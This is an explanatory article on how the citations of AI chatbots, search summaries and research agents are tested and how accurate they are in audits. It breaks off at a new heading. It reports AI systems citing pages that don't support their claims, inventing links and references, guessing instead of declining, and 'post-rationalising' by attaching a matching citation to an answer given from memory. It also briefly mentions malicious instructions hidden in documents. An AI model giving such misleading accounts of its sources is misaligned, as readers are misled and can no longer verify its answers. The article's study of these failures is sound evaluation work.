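Companies disclose little about how their chatbots rank sources. OpenAI pointed NPR to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and includes an instruction to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. NPR's results suggest that the companies only partly achieve these aims. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false story than in those that succeeded.

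Chatbots sometimes assess their sources. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. If so, developers could improve answers by making chatbots recheck the evidence automatically, though this would require more computation.

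Companies also correct individual failures after journalists report them. Microsoft's Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company. Google and ChatGPT stopped naming Germain as a hot dog champion, according to Gizmodo. Google's AI Overview instead stated that no technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. In response to follow-up questions, it described the case as an example of misinformation but linked to neither Germain's website nor his BBC article.

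## How is a citation tested?

Most tests of citations check only whether the cited text supports the statement next to it, not whether the source is good. A few check whether the model used that text to write its answer, which is harder to find out.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard for judging whether a source supports a statement, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]."

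Raters apply the standard in two steps. They first see the answer and the earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they understand everything the answer asserts. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The reply "He was 25 years old" passes this step because the conversation makes clear who "he" is and what time is meant, but "It was 25" fails. Raters then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the answer. Here the source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. That makes him 25, so the answer passes even though no sentence in the source states his age.

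Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because raters who can see it may fill in missing details themselves. In the second step, an answer fails if it leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. Five people judged each answer because some cases still depend on the rater. For example, to accept that the *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes in total, a rater has to add up three running times and know that the three films in the source make up the trilogy. AIS deliberately does not cover whether the source is trustworthy or correct.

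*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) turns this standard into a test for question-answering systems. The system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to a passage in a fixed collection, such as the paragraphs of Wikipedia. Raters answer both AIS questions about each result, the majority decides whether it passes, and the score is the share of questions that pass. The researchers preferred raters to a list of correct responses because a question can have several acceptable answers, each supported by many passages. They found GopherCite's score of 80% hard to interpret because its developers had explained little about why raters skipped so many questions.

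### Recall and precision

A longer answer contains many statements and citations, and some may be sound while others are not. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, score such answers with two measures:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need support}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

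Suppose an answer makes five statements that need support and contains eight citations. The first three statements have two sound citations each. The fourth has two citations that don't support it, and the fifth has none. Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a single score, the harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 67\%$$

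A system could easily raise one of the measures at the expense of the other. Here are two ways of citing sources for the same five statements, next to the original:

| Citations | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F₁ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, as above | 60 | 75 | 67 |
| Fifty pages for every statement, two of which support it | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| One sound citation in the whole answer | 20 | 100 | 33 |

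The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so neither trick earns a high one. A system can still get nearly perfect scores on both measures by copying a passage word for word and citing it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) guards against this in its benchmark, ALCE, by also measuring whether the answer is fluent and correct. A whole copied passage reads badly as an answer, and copying only its first two sentences usually leaves out part of what the question asked for.

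ALCE also uses the names "recall" and "precision", but it treats partial support differently. For example, the sentence "Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol" might cite one page that covers only the heart and another that covers only cholesterol. Together they support the sentence, and both benchmarks count both citations as good. The scores differ if the sentence also cites a third page, again about cholesterol. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation if the citations together fully support the statement and none does so alone, so precision is 3/3. ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the others still support the statement without it. Each cholesterol page is irrelevant because the other is there, so precision drops to 1/3, although removing both would leave the sentence unsupported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge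 that their rule overlooks some cases of partial support.

The tests also differ on which statements need a source. Liu and colleagues exclude questions to the user and remarks about the system itself, but require a citation for every claim about the outside world, including obvious ones such as that the Pope is Catholic. LaMDA's crowdworkers would have exempted that claim as common knowledge. ALCE counts every sentence, because its developers found that almost all of them needed a citation. Schreieder and colleagues found nine studies that reused ALCE as a benchmark, so its choices have shaped a good deal of later research.

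### Letting a program do the checking

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most researchers now automate at least part of the work. A program typically splits the answer into single claims, drops those that don't need a citation and uses a model to check whether the source entails each of the rest. A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source would also have to accept the claim. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this task, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Other tests use a general-purpose language model. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which checks long research reports, also uses a model to decide whether a sentence needs a citation.

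Splitting sentences into claims matters because one sentence often makes several. If a sentence makes four claims and the source supports three, it scores zero as one sentence but 75% as four claims. The splitting can also introduce errors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the summaries above Google's search results, examined 1,379 of the claims its program had extracted. Only 24 were extracted incorrectly, but the program had missed 273 facts, about one in six. If the missed facts were harder to support than the others, the audit's results would be too favourable.

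### Choices that change the score

Suppose a model cites the right two pages for two statements but swaps the links. Both statements fail if the program compares each one with its own link, but pass if it accepts any page cited in the answer. The first method reflects what readers find when they click a link, while the second checks whether the cited pages support the answer as a whole. The audit of AI Overviews used the second method, so it counted a claim as missing from the sources only if no cited page addressed it.

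Some benchmarks instead accept only one passage, which their developers marked as correct in advance. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) argues that this fails for long documents that repeat the same fact, since a model may cite another passage that states the fact and receive no credit.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives half a point for partial support. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. In one of the paper's examples, an answer has three sentences, of which one has a partly supporting citation, one has a fully supporting citation and one has no citation. The precision is (0.5 + 1)/2, or 75%, and the recall is (0.5 + 1)/3, or 50%. Liu and colleagues' rule would give 50% and 33% for the same answer.

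The TREC judges checked only the first citation for each sentence, because systems could cite up to 20 passages and the budget did not allow more. A sentence that draws on two sources could therefore get only partial credit, even if it cited both.

A checking program may also be unable to read a page, or may receive only the beginning of a long one and miss the passage that supports the claim. Suppose two of the eight citations in the earlier example failed only because the pages blocked automated visitors. Counting them as failures gives a precision of 75%, and leaving them out gives 100%. Neither rule is always right, because a dead link is useless to the reader too, but a page that blocks programs may open normally for a person. ALCE avoids the problem by using a fixed collection of 100-word passages, though this makes it less realistic, since real chatbots cite whole web pages.

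Finally, the model that acts as judge makes mistakes, and these don't simply cancel out. Let $s$ be the true share of supported claims, $a$ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The measured score is then

$$\text{measured support} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

If $a$ is 95% and $b$ is 15%, the judge gives 63% to a system with a true score of 60% and 87% to one with a true score of 90%, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 24.

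### How often judges agree with people

Thakur and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human judges on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. Both chose between full, partial and no support, and they gave the same label 56% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

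A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Given how often GPT-4o and the human judges used each label, they would have agreed by chance about 34% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o chose "no support" less often than the human judges did, for 18% of the pairs compared with 35%.

On other questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have influenced them, so the higher agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o was right more often.

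GPT-4o was better at comparing systems. Its ranking of the 45 entries correlated with the human ranking at a Kendall's tau of more than 0.79, so the two rankings put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. A judge like this can help a developer choose between two systems even if neither system's score is accurate.

The human judges were not always right either. Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge only about a third of the time. Some original judges had missed supporting text in the middle of a passage, or seemed to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o could not tell police from security specialists and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o more closely than that person did. But two models may make the same mistakes,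 so a second model is a weaker check than another person.

More recent tests found much closer agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model and two people judged whether quotes supported 70 clinical claims, again with three labels. The model agreed with one person on 91.4% of the claims and with the other on 88.6%, and the two people agreed on 91.4%. The kappas were between 0.81 and 0.86. Whenever the model disagreed with a person, the model was stricter, the opposite of GPT-4o's tendency. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal reports, the kappa between the judge model and an expert was 0.82. *Verified Misguidance* reports kappas from 0.79 to 0.88 for five kinds of judgement about citations.

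These results are encouraging, but the samples are small, and researchers often choose them to contain a set number of each label. Good agreement on short clinical quotes also may not carry over to long web pages. People also disagree with each other, mostly over partial support. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the judge models agreed with one of them on 80.4% to 90.2% of a larger set of 102. One of these models, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that this person had accepted. The researchers think it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly, which would mean the disagreement comes partly from different standards and not only from mistakes.

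### Did the model use the page?

All of these tests cover only the finished answer and its sources, so they can't show whether the model relied on a page or found it afterwards. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate an answer from sources that contributed to it. If a model states the Moon's diameter from memory and a search then finds a fact sheet with the same figure, the fact sheet corroborates the answer, while the contributing sources are the training documents from which the model learned the figure. GopherCite's developers claimed only that its quotes corroborate its answers.

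Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation: the model must have received the document, the document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. They call it "post-rationalisation" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. Asked for the capital of Germany, such a model might write "Berlin" and cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the name appears there. Checking whether the page supports the answer would catch that citation, but would miss one to a page that confirms the answer but had no effect on it.

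### ContextCite: removing sentences to see what changes

If a model relied on a passage, removing the passage should make its answer less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a method that works with existing language models:

1. Split the documents that the model received into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
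3. Calculate the probability that the model would now give to its original answer. It doesn't write a new one.
4. Repeat this with other random selections.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences are present.

The formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

$p$ is the probability of the original answer, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The left-hand side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, so it is easier to predict with a sum. If adding one sentence raises the probability from 10% to 90%, the left-hand side goes from about −2.2 to 2.2, and the sentence gets a weight of about 4.4.

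The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of trials needed. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 trials with random selections of sentences were enough, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. ContextCite did as well as or better than the alternatives, which included looking for sentences similar to the answer and measuring the model's attention to each sentence. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss because no sentence supports the mistake. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the documents, ContextCite ranked them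 as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

The method needs the model's probabilities, which people using a chatbot normally can't see, and explaining one piece of text takes 64 extra runs of the model, according to *Tokengeist* (2026). It can also make a sentence that was enough to produce the answer look unimportant if another sentence states the same fact. When the answer becomes unlikely only if both are missing, the fit gives each about half the weight that a single sentence would have received.

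A more serious problem is that the scores may not show whether an answer came from the cited text or from the model's memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that scores from ContextCite and other methods were no better than chance at separating text that the model had just learned from and text that repeated what it already knew, although one would expect scores near zero when an answer came from memory. A high score shows that a sentence made the answer more likely, but the model might have answered correctly without it.

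### Planting words in the wrong page

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding misleading text. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to write answers with citations, and gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and ran the model again. The altered passage contained the phrase but no relevant information, so a model that cited passages for their content should not have cited it.

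The model cited the passage containing the planted phrase 12% of the time when the passage was about something unrelated, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70% of the time. The test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, although Wallat and colleagues describe the 57% as the share of citations that are unfaithful. They acknowledge that adding text may change how the model arrives at its answer.

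Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and added a control:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another statement. The model had cited all of these passages before the planting and cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90% of the time afterwards, so the high rate is not an effect of the planting. The planting did raise the rate of citations for the statement in question, by 11 to 20 points.

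In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan added four words to relevant passages that the model had not cited for the statement. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The model switched citations in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, or about one in eight overall. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it switched for only 2.9%. Versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

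These rates are far below Wallat and colleagues' 57%. The two experiments used different models and planted different phrases, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every statement, whether or not its words reappeared. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered most. Khan and Bhuyan also note that some of the switches may not be unfaithful. The model is instructed to answer from the passages, and the doctored passage does contain the words, so the model may simply be following instructions. A citation that doesn't switch may still be unfaithful, because the model may have answered from memory and then chosen the best match. The experiments show that citations can depend on matching words, but they don't show what overall share of citations is unfaithful.

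### Looking inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1, using the version with 8 billion parameters. They asked it the same short question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the results of single internal calculations from one run into the other. If a copied result made the model more likely to write an opening bracket for a citation, and less likely to write a full stop, it had contributed to the decision to cite.

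Many components took part in that decision. One of the first steps was to match a name in the question, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important influences. By strengthening the components they had identified, van Dort and Heuss could restore more than 90% of missing citations with hardly any effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening another set of components removed 9 of 13 unnecessary citations.

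This suggests that the model's decision about whether to cite is partly separate from how it works out the answer, which would help explain why a few planted words can change a citation. The document may still have influenced the answer. The experiment used one small model and mostly very simple facts, and larger models may work differently.

### When faithfulness matters

A trustworthy supporting page is usually enough for someone checking a single fact. Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborating sources can also confirm that a legal document meets the requirements of local law, but that a lawyer may want to know which earlier documents its ideas came from as well, since small changes in wording can matter. Developers who want to correct a false answer need to know what produced it, which they can't learn from a page that contradicts the answer.

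Faithfulness also matters to anyone who relies on a system's future answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers that customers have 30 days to return a product and links to the returns policy, which gives the same limit. If the shop later changes the limit to 14 days, a model that took the figure from the policy should give the new one, but a model that took it from memory may still answer "30 days" and link to the updated page. The shop can test for this in advance by changing the number in a test copy of the policy and asking again. Wallat and colleagues' conditions imply that a model that had relied on the page should change its answer or use other evidence. If it still answers "30 days" and cites the altered page, its earlier citation was probably not faithful.

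## How accurate are the citations of today's systems?

In audits from 2026, the sources that leading systems cited supported about 40% to 90% of the claims they were cited for. Much of this spread comes from differences between the audits, but even in the most favourable result, about one claim in nine lacked support.

AI search engines that cite sources have had this problem from the start. In 2023, Liu and colleagues audited search engines that write their own answers and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026).

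### News questions in 2025

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search tools could trace a passage to the news article it came from, as described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results.

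The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37%, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025), and Grok 3 on 94%, according to Search Engine Land. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken URLs. Some of the publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers, which may have prevented the tools from reading their articles. In those cases the tools should have declined to answer, but they generally guessed.

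Tracing a quotation is an unusual task, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, came closer to everyday use. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. This category includes answers with no source as well as claims that the cited source does not support.

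Gemini accounted for most of the significant sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. Without Gemini, the average was about 18%. Missing links may explain much of Gemini's result. A study of about 14,000 logged conversations by Strauss, Yang and colleagues found that Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, according to the abstract reproduced in Price (2025), *Working Paper*.

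When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based its answer partly on a satirical radio segment, which it misquoted and presented as fact. It linked this material to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between its two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

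### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion people. Three audits in 2026 checked whether the cited pages support the Overviews' claims. The largest, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 43.3% of cited statements on health questions lacked support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a result between these two. Webb's company, Oumi, did that audit at the request of *The New York Times* and sells the technology behind the model it used to check the claims.

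| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of searches | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Trending searches | Short factual questions | Health questions |
| Items checked | 98,020 claims | 4,876 claims | 12,175 cited statements |
| Compared with | All pages the overview cites | Only the passages its links point to | The pages cited for that statement |
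| Checking model | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Supported (%) | 89.0 | 67 | 47.1, or 56.7 after correction |

Subject matter alone doesn't explain the gap between the first and last columns. Health was the best-supported category in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8%, although that category included only 74 overviews.

The questions were very different, however. About three-quarters of the trending searches were one to three words long, and half were about sport. The health questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about medical problems, and averaged 44 words. Harder questions probably lead to worse citations, but the effect within Agnoli and colleagues' data is small. HallOumi classified 52.2% of statements as supported in answers to the simplest questions and 46.3% in answers to the most complex. Leaving out questions longer than 44 words did not change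 the main conclusions.

The standard of support probably matters more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, so a correct claim with the wrong link could pass their audit but fail the one by Agnoli and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single claims. Agnoli and colleagues' overviews averaged 283 words and about seven statements, or roughly 40 words per statement, so many statements must have contained several claims. If each claim has an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, the chance that a statement with three claims has full support is

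$$0.89^3 \approx 70\%$$

In practice, unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews, so the effect would be smaller. But it could still account for a good part of the gap.

The checking model explains about ten points. Agnoli and colleagues had people judge 100 statements, of which they considered 67 supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 (76.1%) and 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). Correcting its raw score of 47.1% for these two rates gives

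$$\frac{0.471 - 0.091}{0.761 - 0.091} \approx 56.7\%$$

The 95% interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction relies on only 100 statements. The verdicts from Xu and colleagues' checker matched people's in 98 of 100 cases and were too favorable in the other two.

The two teams' handling of unreadable pages has the opposite effect, because treating such pages alike would widen the gap. Xu and colleagues did not download posts from social media, so they counted claims supported only by such a post as failures. If every doubtful case were supported, the unsupported share would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues left out statements that might have had support on an unreadable page, which can only have raised their score.

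The two figures describe different uses of AI Overviews, so neither is an overall measure of accuracy. Someone who makes a short search and is willing to read all the links can expect to find support for most claims, but someone who asks a long medical question and clicks the link beside a sentence will find much more often that it doesn't support the sentence. Agnoli and colleagues also found 4,996 factual statements with no citation. If these count as failures, only about 40% of the factual statements they could assess had a supporting citation.

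Newer versions don't necessarily cite better evidence. Webb compared 158 questions before and after Google moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were correct and also contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the *New York Times* article about the audit, reports Google's objection that the test questions contain errors and don't reflect what people search for. That is a fair objection to treating the figures as typical, but it doesn't explain the change, because the questions were the same both times. Webb also checked only the passages that Google's links point to, so the missing support may have been elsewhere on the page.

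The article also describes a case that is hard to score. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the overview's three links, one led to a Facebook post that didn't include the date, one to a travel blog with inexact information, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

### Are the cited pages any good?

Xu and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues seem to disagree about this too. Xu's team found that the websites AI Overviews cite are more credible than those on the first page of Google's ordinary results, scoring an average of 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agnoli's team found that the ordinary results were better on four of six criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding and has an identifiable, qualified author.

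Most of the disagreement disappears when the audits make the same comparison. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with only the top five results. When Xu and colleagues did this, the top five also scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources, at 0.740 against 0.734, and the first result scored 0.777. Results further down the page lower the average, partly because half of all first-page links lead to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Both audits found only small differences between the overviews' sources and the top five. An overview's sources are thus a little worse than the results people are most likely to read, and better than the rest of the page.

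Neither team's measure shows whether a page is correct. Agnoli and colleagues also assessed the content of the overviews against lists of what physicians thought each answer should and shouldn't contain. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Among the overviews for which physicians had named specific false or potentially harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% made at least one of those claims.

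The correlation between an overview's accuracy and its share of supported statements was only 0.01, and overviews with no sources did as well as the others on accuracy and completeness combined. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mostly from memory and add matching citations afterwards, but they can't confirm this from their data. A simpler explanation is that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, which checking the existing citations can't reveal. HallOumi's mistakes would weaken any correlation further.

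### Deep research agents

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report, so a reader faces far more citations than in an overview. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. A program extracted each sentence and its citation and fetched the page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for eight of the models:

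| Model | Link works (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

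A quick look at the links would suggest that nearly all of these citations are sound. The three models with downloadable weights produced reports with valid citations for only 17 to 40% of the questions.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches. With a limit of 2, the judge found support for 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations. That share fell to 45.9% with a limit of 10 and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble keeping apart facts from so many sources.

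The way the program assigns citations may also have contributed. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own. If a four-sentence paragraph ends with a link that supports only the last sentence, the agent scores 25%, even though it may have meant to cite only that sentence. If agents that search more also write longer passages between links, their scores will fall even if their citations are no worse. Onweller and colleagues did not test this.

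There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page when assessing relevance. The paper doesn't make clear whether the same limit applied to the fact check. If it did, the judge would have missed any support further down the page. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but don't report how often it agreed with people. The number of questions is also uncertain. The paper gives 130, but several success rates, such as 83.3%, can't come from 130 questions and could come from 30.

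Other tests give higher scores. On DeepResearch Bench, from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94%, according to Rao and colleagues. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the questions alone can't explain the difference. DeepResearch Bench also assumes that the cited pages will open, and it tested different systems with a different judge. On DRACO, a benchmark from February 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The ranking within each test is probably more reliable than the percentages. None of these tests traces a claim to its source and then checks whether that source is reliable, a gap that *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds in every current benchmark for research agents.

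### Invented references

Some citations point to pages or papers that do not exist. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and agents, most of them from 2025. When a link was dead, they searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had ever existed. If they found no saved copy, they counted the link as invented.

By this measure, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. Counting pages that had since disappeared, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links were dead, depending on the model. The Gemini agent cited about 113 links per report, so a typical report had around 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research agent cited 41 links per report and invented 3.5% of them, or one or two per report.

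Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary models, so the difference seems to come from how individual systems are built. Rao and colleagues also call their figures lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented.

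Newer models may do better. In Onweller and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, though that test used different questions and a different method of opening pages.

Models invent references far more often when they cite from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and, in April and July 2026, asked models without web access to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

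Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 got every detail right most often, in 54.6% of its responses, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%.

Models also gave false details for real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited an identifiable paper in 76.6% of its responses, but only 28.7% of those responses listed the correct authors. Models typically named the right first author and made up the others. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart with the database number of a paper on orthodontics, an error that checking the title alone would not have revealed.

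The newest models hardly ever invent references on a narrower task. *NitiBench+* (2026), published in November, tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, both newer than any model in Topaz and colleagues' study, invented 0.2% of the citations they gave from memory. The problem may remain in biomedicine, where the literature is much larger than a country's laws and a citation needs a title, a list of authors and an identifier rather than just the name of a law and a section number. The test also checked only whether the cited section existed, not whether it supported the answer.

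Access to documents almost eliminates invented citations if the model uses it. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models in *NitiBench+* invented none or almost none of the sections they cited. Qwen3-8B, which rarely or never called the tool, still invented 19.2%. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose up to ten references from a list of papers, and at most 1.2% of their citations matched nothing on the list. Invented links are more common on the open web, which suggests that some systems write addresses from memory even though they can search.

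### Asking the same question twice

A reader who repeats a question will often get different sources. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two lists, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{sources in both lists}}{\text{sources in either list}}$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. If two answers cite ten sources each and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

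In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times on 27 April 2026. The reports typically cited 79 web pages each, and the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, or about two shared pages. The overlap in the organisations, products and other names they mentioned was somewhat higher, with a median of 0.12. The study tested one system on one very open question, so the result may be extreme.

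Short answers are more consistent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites that appeared in repeated answers, rather than the exact pages. The overlap was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. An overlap of 0.50 means that two lists of equal length share two-thirds of their websites. The overlap varied little with the number of citations in an answer.

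Even a tool for scholars can give quite different references when asked the same question again. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) tested Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, with the same queries on two occasions. For one query, 21 of the 22 references in the first report appeared again in the second. For another, only 13 of 38 did.

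When a system cites different sources each time it is asked the same question, it is harder to check someone else's answer by repeating the question. The new sources are not necessarily worse, since many pages may support the same fact. But because the citations vary, an audit that runs each question once may give a fair average for the system and still be a poor guide to any particular answer.

### Pages that a system finds but doesn't cite

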